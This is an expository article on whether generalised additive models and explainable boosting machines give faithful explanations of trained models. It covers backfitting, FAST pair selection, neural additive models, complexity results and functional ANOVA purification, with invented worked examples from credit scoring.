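# Are generalised additive models faithful explanations of what a trained model does?

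## What an additive explanation can be faithful to

A generalised additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that makes its predictions by addition. It takes the features of a case, meaning the recorded facts about it, converts each one into a number by a rule of its own, and sums the numbers. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the class in the 1980s as a loosening of linear regression: a feature's effect may follow a curve instead of a straight line, but the effects still add. In symbols:

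g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fp(xp)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a case with features x1 to xp, and b0 is a constant. Each function f1 to fp is called a term, and the curve of a one-feature term, plotted against the feature's value, is called its shape function. The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. If g leaves E[y] unchanged, the model is an additive regression. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the same form works for classification with a logistic link. The terms then add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not.

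Suppose a lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default. In this invented example, the constant is −2, two missed payments last year contribute +1.5, and the applicant's income contributes −0.5. These add up to log-odds of −1, or a probability of about 27%. The additive explanation of this prediction is the list of contributions: +1.5 for the missed payments and −0.5 for the income.

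Any other applicant with two missed payments gets the same +1.5, rich or poor. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, attribute the readability of GAMs to this property, since a reader can plot and study each curve separately. The property is also their main restriction, because a sum of single-feature terms cannot express an interaction between features, such as missed payments being a worse sign in a poor applicant than in a rich one. Some GAMs, usually called GA2Ms, therefore add terms for selected pairs of features, and the list then has an entry for each of those pairs.

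Whether such a list is true can matter legally. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a US creditor that refuses an application must state its principal reasons, and that the official interpretation of the rule requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the same list of contributions can be true of one thing and false of another, as a function small enough to check by hand shows.

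### A function with an interaction

Suppose a trained model takes two features, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and computes f = 2a + b + 2ab. It has four possible inputs.

| a | b | 2a + b | 2ab | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

When a is +1, moving b from −1 to +1 raises the output by 6, from −1 to 5. When a is −1, the same move lowers the output by 2, from −1 to −3. The effect of b changes sign with a, so b has no single contribution that holds for every value of a. In the terms of *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), f is not additively separable, meaning it cannot be written as a function of a plus a function of b. A different link function would not help either, because a strictly increasing link can change the size of a difference but not its sign.

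Suppose an analyst drops the product and explains f with the additive model 2a + b. For the input (+1, −1), the list of contributions is +2 for a and −1 for b, which total 1. This list explains exactly how 2a + b arrives at its output, but it is wrong about f, which gives −1 for the same input. If f perfectly matches the process that generated the data, the list is also wrong about that process.

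### The additive model, the other model and the data

A list of terms can therefore be faithful to any of three things: the additive model's own computation, the behaviour of another trained model, or the process that produced the data. The right method depends on which of these is meant, and people who ask for an explanation do not always say. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They explained the model with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features. The interventional version, which breaks the correlations between features, gave body mass index no credit, while the observational version, which keeps them, gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses.

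Chen and colleagues found that each version suited a different task. On loan data, changing an applicant's features in the order of the interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than using the observational order, which is what a refused applicant would want. In a search for the genes behind a simulated drug response, the observational values recovered more of the true genes from a sparse model.

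An explanation can also describe a model correctly but mislead people about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses neural networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that drive a network's output, picked out the markers that distinguish left from right on the film. The maps were correct. When researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's films, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Recognising that the markers were spurious predictors and the lung tissue was not required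 knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

Better accuracy would not close the gap between describing a model and describing the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin imagine two models that agree with a phenomenon on every input, where only the first has the same structure as the phenomenon. Both models can be described faithfully, but only the description of the first also describes the phenomenon.

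Even a GAM can have a term for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. The GAM then correctly shows a term for age, even though age alone carries no information about who is ill.

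### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Three other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness.

Predictive accuracy measures how well a model matches the world, so a model that is wrong half the time can still have a perfectly faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct answers, because people need explanations of a model's mistakes at least as much as of its successes.

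Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

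When an explanation is itself a model that can make predictions, such as an additive surrogate (a GAM trained to reproduce another model's outputs), its fidelity is measured by how closely its outputs agree with the original model's. Usage varies, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats fidelity and faithfulness together and, for explanations that can simulate the model, defines both by how closely the explanation approximates the model's output.

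A surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions fairly well and still be false about what the model computes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and makes no explicit use of race. Since both features correlate with race, a surrogate that uses race could approximate the model's predictions. According to Rudin, something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The race coefficient described ProPublica's model exactly, but COMPAS itself may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal record.

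Even once faithfulness is defined, there are different ways to measure it. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the features named in an explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive verdict, an explanation that names only "superb" passes on sufficiency and fails on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the explanations themselves, which leave unclear what is being claimed. A reader may take a list of numbers as a forecast of what happens when a feature changes, as a ranking of the features, or as a way to pick out the top few, and the same list can be right on one reading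 and wrong on another.

### Behaviour and mechanism

"Reasoning process" in the definition of faithfulness is also ambiguous. A programmer could implement the function f above by computing 2a + b + 2ab, by looking up the output in a table with four entries, or by first checking a and then computing 2 + 3b if a is +1 and −2 − b if a is −1. All three programs give the same outputs, so we can't tell which one is running from inputs and outputs alone.

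Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation and the model to produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's internal steps, so that their intermediate values agree layer by layer. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), post-hoc explanations, which are computed after a model is trained, are typically meant to meet the behavioural standard. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns a version of that standard into a test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

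For most uses of a list of contributions, the explanation only has to match the model's behaviour, provided that it does so on all inputs and not only the recorded ones. "The effect of b changes sign with a" is true of f however the programmer wrote it. The surrogate that uses race would fail if somebody changed the race entry and left age and criminal record alone, because the original's output would not change. High fidelity on recorded cases can hide this difference, since race and criminal record vary together in those cases. A claim about the model's mechanism, for instance that it multiplies a by b, requires examining its internals.

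With a GAM, the two standards are nearly the same. The program looks up each feature's value on its curve, adds the results and applies the inverse link function, so the list of contributions records the steps. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof, citing attention weights in language models, which researchers once read as explanations and later doubted. For a GAM, the claim can be proved by adding up the contributions and comparing the total with the output.

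The guarantee covers only the additive part, though. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a language model, Steerling-8B, with an additive layer of human-readable concepts just before the output. Each output score can be split exactly among the parts of that layer, but a transformer works out how strongly each concept is present, and the sum does not explain that step.

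### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Rudin argues that nobody should explain one model with another for high-stakes decisions. A post-hoc explanation that was completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original in readable form, so the original would be superfluous. An explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a person holding a single explanation cannot tell which group it belongs to. Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start, which seems to lose little accuracy in many applications. For example, a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

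The argument is sound for explanations that stand in for the whole model, as an additive surrogate does. Any explanation that matches f on all four inputs has to include the interaction, which makes it the same function as f. The argument is weaker against partial statements. For example, "When a is −1, raising b lowers the output" is entirely true of f without standing in for the whole model.

The more practical reply is that the people who need an explanation often did not build the model and cannot replace it. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) lists the usual reasons: the model is proprietary, outsiders can only query it, or they cannot modify it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same situation and audits risk scores, including COMPAS, by training transparent models to mimic them. Even companies that select their own models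 may have few options. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) observes that insurance and lending firms usually lack the staff to develop custom interpretable models, so they use off-the-shelf general-purpose ones.

This shows that approximate explanations are needed, but not that they are good. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the approximation itself. It argues that scientists learn from simplified models all the time, and that an explanation that is false in places can still yield knowledge if its users know where it is false and test what it suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation of a complex model to lose something, and ask for degrees of faithfulness, by task or by region of the input space, rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

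Both positions assume somebody who wants to find the errors. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. Several explanations of the same decision are usually available, so the provider can pick the one that suits it, and an outsider can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An auditor who fits a surrogate to somebody else's model at least partly avoids this problem, because the auditor chooses the method. The problem remains when a lender explains its own refusals, and because the lender also chose the model, it would find Rudin's advice hard to rebut.

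## How additive models are fitted, and why their terms can be read exactly

A flexible curve is easy to fit to one feature, because an analyst can estimate the outcome at a given value by averaging nearby cases. This is hard with ten features, because hardly any case has neighbours that are close on all ten. In 1981 Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle proposed adding up several one-dimensional curves, each a function of a weighted sum of the features. These curves are hard to read because each can depend on many features at once. Leo Breiman and Friedman (1985) gave every feature its own curve and also transformed the outcome.

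In *Generalized Additive Models*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) kept one curve per feature and added the curves on the scale of a link function, so the same method covers measurements, yes-or-no outcomes and survival times. They published a book of the same title in 1990.

### Smoothing a single feature

A smoother turns a scatter of points into a curve. At each point, Hastie and Tibshirani's smoother fits a straight line to the nearest points and uses the line's height there as the height of the curve. The span is the share of points that count as near. If the span covers only the point itself, the curve passes through every outcome, including the noise, and if it covers all the points, the curve is an ordinary regression line that misses any bend.

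Hastie and Tibshirani chose the span by cross-validation, which leaves out each case in turn and predicts it from the others. Error on the cases used to fit the curve would be a useless guide, because a curve through every point has no error. They also accepted a smoother curve than the one with the lowest cross-validated error if it raised that error by less than 1%.

Splines are another common choice. A spline is a chain of short polynomial pieces, usually cubic, that join smoothly. A smoothing spline is the curve s that minimises

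Σ (yᵢ − s(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ s″(x)² dx

The sum measures how far the curve is from the outcomes. The integral is the smoothing penalty, which is zero for a straight line and grows as the curve bends more. The number λ sets how heavily bending is penalised.

As a simplified example, take three equally spaced cases with outcomes 0, 3 and 0, and measure bending by the square of s₁ − 2s₂ + s₃. With λ = 0, the fitted values equal the outcomes. With λ = 1/6, they are 0.5, 2 and 0.5. As λ grows without limit, they approach 1, 1 and 1, a flat line at the mean. The peak at 2 is part of the model with λ = 1/6, and the model uses it for every prediction there, but its height depends on both λ and the data.

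### Backfitting

Backfitting extends a one-feature smoother to many features:

1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Choose a feature. From each outcome, subtract the constant and the current contributions of all the other features.
3. Smooth what is left, the partial residuals, against the chosen feature. The result replaces that feature's curve.
4. Centre the new curve by subtracting its average over the cases.
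5. Move to the next feature, and keep cycling until the curves stop changing.

Centring is necessary because adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another changes no prediction. Once every curve averages zero, the constant has only one possible value. Step 3 works with any regression-type smoother, as SAS's *Backfitting and Local Scoring Algorithms* points out. The gam package for R, documented in CRAN's *Package 'gam'*, uses backfitting to combine smoothing splines with local regression.

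Six invented cases show why one pass is not enough. In each case the outcome equals 2a + b, where the features a and b are each +1 or −1. Two cases have both features at +1, two have both at −1, and the other two are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The smoother here averages the partial residuals at each value of the feature.

| Pass | Contribution of a = +1 | Contribution of b = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.333 | 0.889 |
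| 2 | 2.037 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 2.004 | 0.999 |

Cases with a = +1 usually have b = +1, so the first average for a includes part of b's effect. The next pass subtracts b's fitted curve, which reduces a's share. Each pass cuts the remaining error to a ninth of its previous size. If a and b agreed in all six cases, the first pass would assign the full 3 to a and none to b, and no later pass would change that. Other ways of dividing the 3 between a and b would then fit the data equally well.

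Yes-or-no outcomes need an extra step, because the log-odds of something that has already happened are infinite. Hastie and Tibshirani's solution, local scoring, replaces each outcome y with a working value:

z = current log-odds + (y − p) / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the model currently predicts, and y is 1 or 0. An applicant with p = 0.5 who defaulted gets a working value of 0 + 0.5/0.25 = 2, and one who repaid gets −2. The procedure smooths the working values, giving each case the weight p(1 − p), then recalculates p and repeats until the predictions settle.

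### Explainable boosting machines

Trees can take the place of splines. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) compared the two as shape functions, along with several ways of fitting them, including gradient boosting. Boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees leave. Ordinary boosted trees mix features freely. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as open-source software, allows each tree only one feature:

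1. Sort the values of each feature into bins, commonly a few hundred.
2. Fit a small tree to the current errors using the first feature alone, and add a small fraction of its output to the model. This fraction is the learning rate.
3. Recalculate the errors and do the same for the second feature, and so on. After the last feature, start again with the first.
4. After thousands of rounds, add up all the trees for each feature. The result is a table with one number per bin.
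5. Repeat the whole procedure on resampled versions of the data and average the tables.

For the best accuracy and interpretability, Nori and colleagues recommended 5,000 rounds, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 resampled datasets, with further resampling inside each run.

The low learning rate keeps the feature fitted first from absorbing an effect that it should share with other features. In the six cases above, a full-size first step gives b = +1 a contribution of 1.67 if b is fitted first and 0.89 if it is fitted second. At a learning rate of 0.01, b's first step is 0.0167 if it is fitted first and 0.0166 if second, so the order hardly matters and the two features build up their contributions together.

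A single-feature tree splits the feature's range into intervals and assigns each interval one number. A sum of such trees for the same feature does this with more intervals, so an EBM's shape function is a step function that can be stored as a table with one number per interval. The thousands of trees can be discarded after training because the table gives the same outputs. Averaging models trained on resampled datasets preserves this form, because the average of several sums of table entries is the sum of the averaged entries.

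### Adding pairs with FAST

A reader can inspect the pair terms of a GA2M as heat maps. Choosing which pairs to include is hard because 100 features make 4,950 possible pairs. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) first fit all the single-feature terms and freeze them, then fit pair terms to the errors that remain.

A quick test called FAST ranks the candidate pairs. For each pair, it makes one cut in the range of each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants. It predicts the average remaining error in each quadrant and measures how much squared error is left. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the one that leaves the least squared error. Running totals of the errors and case counts let it evaluate each combination without going through the data again.

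Suppose the four inputs to the function f = 2a + b + 2ab from the previous section are equally common, and the first stage has learned 2a + b. The remaining errors are 2ab, which is +2 when a and b agree and −2 when they differ. Splitting on a alone doesn't reduce the error, because the remaining errors average zero on both sides, and the same is true for b. Splitting on both, into four quadrants, removes the error completely. Lou and colleagues found this problem with ordinary regression trees, which choose one split at a time and so make their first split almost at random. For the pair terms, they therefore search for three cuts together, one on one feature and two on the other.

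On 10,000 cases from a synthetic function with 11 interacting pairs of features, FAST took about ten seconds to rank ten of the true pairs at the top and the eleventh below a false pair. Grove, which compares full models with and without each interaction, found all 11 but took almost a week. FAST ranks pairs less accurately when there are many pairs and few cases. With 100 features, it needed about a million cases to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair outranks every false one.

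Correlated features can also produce false pairs. Lou and colleagues made x6, a feature the synthetic function does not use, correlate at 0.95 with x1, which interacts with x2. FAST then proposed the pair (x2, x6). When boosting fitted that pair alongside the true ones, its weight quickly shrank. If a false pair keeps some weight, it still affects the model's predictions, so a faithful list of contributions has to include it.

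The number of pairs depends partly on computing power. Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 in their experiments. Each pair's term is as exact as any other, but few readers would study 1,000 heat maps. To help readers, Lou and colleagues rank the terms by the standard deviation of their contributions across the data.

### Neural additive models

A neural additive model is the same sum with a small neural network for each feature. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, describe a typical design with three hidden layers and 6,401 parameters per feature. All the networks train together on the prediction error, so they don't need to be fitted in turn as in backfitting. Each network still receives only one number, and plotting its output against that number gives the shape function, which can be read without understanding the network's parameters.

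Radenovic and colleagues' own variant trains one network to produce a set of basic curves, and each feature's shape function is a weighted sum of them. This uses fewer parameters when there are many features.

### Reading a prediction by hand

Suppose the lender from the previous section fits an EBM with two features and one pair term. The constant is −2, and the tables below are invented.

| Missed payments last year | Contribution |
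|---|---|
| None | −0.3 |
| One | +0.6 |
| Two or more | +1.5 |

| Income | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | +0.7 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | +0.1 |
| Above 40,000 | −0.5 |

The pair table has nine cells, and the cell for two or more missed payments and an income above 40,000 holds −0.4. An applicant earns 45,000 and missed two payments. The prediction is

−2 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −1.4

This is the log-odds of default. The odds are e^−1.4, or about 0.247, and the probability is 0.247/1.247, or about 20%.

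Apart from the pair term, the missed payments always add 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The change in probability depends on the applicant's starting probability.

| Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 2 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 12% | 38% | 26 |
| −0.75 | +0.75 | 32% | 68% | 36 |
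| +2 | +3.5 | 88% | 97% | 9 |

Even for one applicant, the missed payments have no fixed value in percentage points. If the lender adds their entry to the constant first, the probability rises from 12% to 38%, a gain of 26 points. If the lender adds it last, the log-odds rise from −2.9 to −1.4 and the probability from 5% to 20%, a gain of 15 points. The final prediction is 20% either way. If a letter told the applicant that missed payments "added 26 points to your risk", that figure would therefore depend on the order in which the lender chose to add the entries.

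Whether the model is additive also depends on the scale. Without the pair term, this model has no interactions in log-odds but many in probability, because the same missed payments change the predicted probability far more for an applicant at 32% than for one at 0.7%.

### What the exact reading leaves open

The terms can be read exactly because the model consists only of the constant, the tables and the link function. Anyone who has these can reproduce every prediction, including those for applicants unlike any in the training data. Radenovic and colleagues call the graphs of a GAM "an exact description" of how it computes a prediction.

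As with the language model Steerling-8B, the exactness covers only the additive part. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) describes an EBM for detecting solitons, a kind of solitary wave, in images of ultracold atoms, using a few physical quantities measured from each image. The EBM's curves cannot show whether an earlier step measured those quantities correctly.

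An exact curve can still be unstable. Radenovic and colleagues found that neural additive models trained repeatedly on the same data, with different random starting points, often produced different curves, especially where data were scarce. Each curve described its own model exactly, but a reader who wants to know how lenders in general should treat an income of 200,000 would have reason to distrust all of them.

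*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an EBM would change if it were retrained on a new dataset. The standard curves are single best estimates, and the usual way to put error bands around them is to refit the model on many resampled datasets, which takes a lot of computation. Fang and colleagues change the boosting procedure so that it averages the trees instead of adding them up. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the errors in each curve then approach a normal distribution as the data grow, which gives confidence bands without the refitting. The proof covers their modified procedures, not the standard EBM.

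### Which explanations are easy to compute

People often want more than a list of contributions. A refused applicant may want to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision, or which facts were enough for a refusal whatever the rest of the application contained. A GAM's tables or curves determine the answers, but finding those answers takes further computation. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how much computation is needed for GAMs without pair terms. For classification, it considers the final yes-or-no decision instead of the log-odds.

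Suppose the lender drops the pair term, adds a table for existing debt (−0.2 if low, +0.3 if high) and refuses anyone whose log-odds are −1 or higher. An applicant with two missed payments, an income of 15,000 and high debt scores −2 + 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the lender refuses. For each feature, compare the applicant's entry with the lowest entry in the table:

| Feature | Applicant's entry | Lowest entry | Gap |
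|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Income | +0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Debt | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The search for the smallest change that reverses the refusal starts with the largest gap. A clean payment record would lower the score by 1.8, to −1.3, so one change is enough. The search for the smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal starts from the lowest possible score, −3, and puts the applicant's actual entries back, again largest gap first. The missed payments raise the score to −1.2, which is still an acceptance. Adding the income raises it to 0, so those two facts guarantee a refusal whatever the debt. Changing the payment record alone would reverse the refusal, although the missed payments alone do not guarantee it. The plain list of contributions does not show this distinction.

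This method requires only the lowest and highest values of each term and a sort. It assumes that each term can reach those values independently of the others. Pair terms would break this assumption, because two terms that share a feature may need different values of it to reach their extremes. Bassan and colleagues leave interactions to future work.

In the table below, "easy" means that computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no method is that fast in every case, if standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP hold.

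| Question | Any GAM, few possible values per feature | Splines, many or continuous values | Neural additive models, many or continuous values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Can this feature ever affect a decision? | Hard | Easy if continuous, otherwise hard | Hard |
| How many of the possible completions keep the decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
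| What are the Shapley values of the decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values of a numerical prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard |

Neural additive models can be hard to analyse because a network can perform a complex computation on a single number. In Bassan and colleagues' proof, the network extracts the number's binary digits and treats each as a yes-or-no choice, so finding the highest output means solving a logic puzzle over all those choices. This rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every network. However, a network trained on income is unlikely to contain such a puzzle, and an analyst can usually find its approximate highest and lowest points by evaluating it on a fine grid.

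Bassan and colleagues put EBMs in the same class as neural additive models when features have many or continuous values. This matters little for EBMs as people normally fit them, because binning leaves each feature with a limited number of possible entries, and a computer can find the lowest and highest by reading through the table. Bassan and colleagues recommend binning to make hard explanations tractable.

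Checking whether a feature can ever affect a decision is unusual because continuous inputs make it easier for splines. If the other features can vary continuously, and the model does not give everyone the same decision, they can bring the score arbitrarily close to the threshold. Even a tiny contribution can then change the decision, so a feature is irrelevant only if its curve is flat. Discrete features leave gaps between the possible scores. A contribution of ±0.1 never matters if no combination of the other features puts the rest of the score within 0.1 of the threshold, and checking this may mean searching a huge number of combinations.

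Counting the completions that keep a decision also becomes impractical as features are added, since 30 features with two values each already have over a billion combinations. Rounding the contributions makes counting easier. If every contribution is a multiple of 0.1, many combinations share the same total, so a program can go through the features one at a time and record only how many combinations reach each total. Bassan and colleagues prove that this kind of shortcut works when each feature has few possible values, and that it also makes a decision's Shapley values practical to compute.

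Shapley values for a numerical prediction need no such search if the features are independent, as Bassan and colleagues assume. A Shapley value averages the change in the expected prediction when a feature's value becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. In a GAM, that change is the feature's contribution minus its average contribution, whatever the order. Fitting centres the terms, so the average is zero and the Shapley value is the feature's entry in the table. A classifier's log-odds are also a numerical prediction, so the lender can read their Shapley values from the table too. The difficulty comes from the threshold, which turns the sum into a yes or no and makes each feature's effect depend on the others.

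## When the same predictions allow different terms

In the previous section, the lender's EBM gave log-odds of −1.4 to an applicant with two missed payments and an income of 45,000. This was the sum of the constant, −2, and contributions of +1.5 for the missed payments, −0.5 for the income and −0.4 for the pair. Suppose a programmer lowers the table entry for two or more missed payments from 1.5 to 1.1, and adds 0.4 to each of the three cells for two or more missed payments in the pair table. No applicant's prediction changes, but this applicant's contributions become +1.1, −0.5 and 0.

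Both lists add up to −1.4, and both match the tables that produced them. Centring the curves stops constants from moving between terms, but part of a feature's curve can still move into a pair term, so centring does not determine which list to use.

Choosing between functions is a separate problem from choosing how to write the terms of one function. Two functions can fit the recorded cases equally well but make different predictions for unrecorded cases. Rewriting the terms of one function cannot settle which function to choose, and the two problems have different remedies.

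### One function written four ways

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. The output is 0.25 if exactly one feature is present and −0.25 if both or neither are. Each row of this table is a correct way to write that function.

| Version | Constant | Each feature, if present | Each feature, if absent | Pair term |
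|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1 if both are present, otherwise 0 |
| "Or" | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +1 if at least one is present, otherwise 0 |
| "Exactly one" | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 if exactly one is present, otherwise 0 |
| Purified | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 if exactly one is present, otherwise −0.25 |

The "and" version suggests that each feature raises the output, with a large penalty for having both, while the "or" version suggests that each feature lowers it. If each feature is present half the time, all the single-feature curves average zero, so centring does not rule out either version.

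The same thing happens with continuous features. The function x1 + x2 + x1x2 can be written as two main effects and an interaction, or as (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which is a single product and a constant.

### Functional ANOVA

A functional decomposition writes one function as a constant, main effects and interactions:

f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + ...

Functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance, selects one of the many possible decompositions by requiring each interaction term to contain only what terms with fewer features cannot express. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the version for independent features to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Giles Hooker set out a version for features that depend on each other in 2007.

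Hooker's version looks for the terms that reproduce f with the smallest squared error, averaged over a population of cases, subject to one condition. For a pair term, the condition is

E[f12(x1, x2) h(x1)] = 0 and E[f12(x1, x2) h(x2)] = 0

for every function h of a single feature, where E is the average over the population. In other words, among all the cases that share a value of x1, the pair term must average zero, and the same goes for x2. If it averaged 0.4 among applicants with two missed payments, that 0.4 would belong in the curve for missed payments. Terms with three or more features have to meet the same condition with respect to all the smaller terms inside them.

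If the features are independent, the terms are easy to calculate. The constant is the average output. A feature's main effect at some value is the average output among cases with that value, minus the constant. The pair term is whatever remains after subtracting the constant and the two main effects.

This recipe fails if the features are correlated. In the six cases from the previous section, a and b agree in four and differ in two. For the function f = 2a + b + 2ab, the average output is 3 when a = +1 and −1.67 when a = −1, so the recipe assigns a slope of 2.33 to a. Part of that slope comes from b, because cases with a = +1 usually have b = +1. Hooker's condition separates the two effects and gives slopes of 2 for a and 1 for b.

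The decomposition is unique only if the population is varied enough. Ferrere and colleagues assume that every combination of feature values within a certain range has at least some minimum probability density. If a and b always agreed, the population would provide no information about cases where they differ, so the condition could not determine a unique set of terms.

Mathematicians already knew that the terms existed for dependent continuous features, but until recently they had no explicit description of the functions each term could be built from. Ferrere and colleagues supply one, which reduces calculating the terms to estimating a list of coefficients. They leave open how quickly these estimates improve with more data.

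### Purification step by step

Purification applies the functional ANOVA rule to a model that somebody has already fitted. Lengerich and colleagues designed their method for models made of tables, such as EBMs and other boosted trees:

1. Take a row of a pair table, meaning all the cells that share one value of the first feature. Calculate its average, weighting each cell by how common it is in the population.
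2. Subtract the average from every cell in the row, and add it to the first feature's own entry for that value.
3. Do the same for the other rows, and then for the columns, moving their averages into the second feature's table.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
5. Centre the single-feature tables by moving their averages into the constant.

Each step subtracts a number in one place and adds it in another, so the predictions stay the same.

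Suppose a and b are independent and each is +1 in three quarters of cases. The function is again f = 2a + b + 2ab, so the pair table starts as 2ab.

| a | b | Pair entry at the start | After clearing the rows | After clearing the columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |

In the row for a = +1, the weighted average is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−2) = 1, so a's entry for +1 rises by 1. Its entry for −1 falls by 1. Clearing the columns then adds 0.5 to b's entry for +1 and subtracts 1.5 from its entry for −1. After centring, the function is

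f = 2 + 3(a − ½) + 2(b − ½) + 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

The slopes are now 3 and 2. If each feature were +1 in half the cases, every row and column of 2ab would already average zero, so purification would move nothing and the slopes would stay at 2 and 1.

One pass is enough here because the features are independent. If they are correlated, removing the column averages makes some of the row averages nonzero again, so the method needs more passes. When Lengerich and colleagues tested it on randomly generated tables and weights, the first pass moved almost everything that had to be moved.

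### Main effects depend on the population

Both decompositions of f are purified, and they describe exactly the same function. They differ only in the population used for the averages. For the input (+1, −1), the contributions are:

| Share of cases with +1 | Constant | a | b | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0 | +2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Three quarters | +2 | +1.5 | −3 | −1.5 | −1 |

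If this were a credit score and a lender had to name the feature that counted most against the applicant, the answer would also depend on the population. In the balanced population, b lowers the applicant's score by 1 point and the pair lowers it by 2. In the other population, b lowers it by 3 points, twice as much as the pair.

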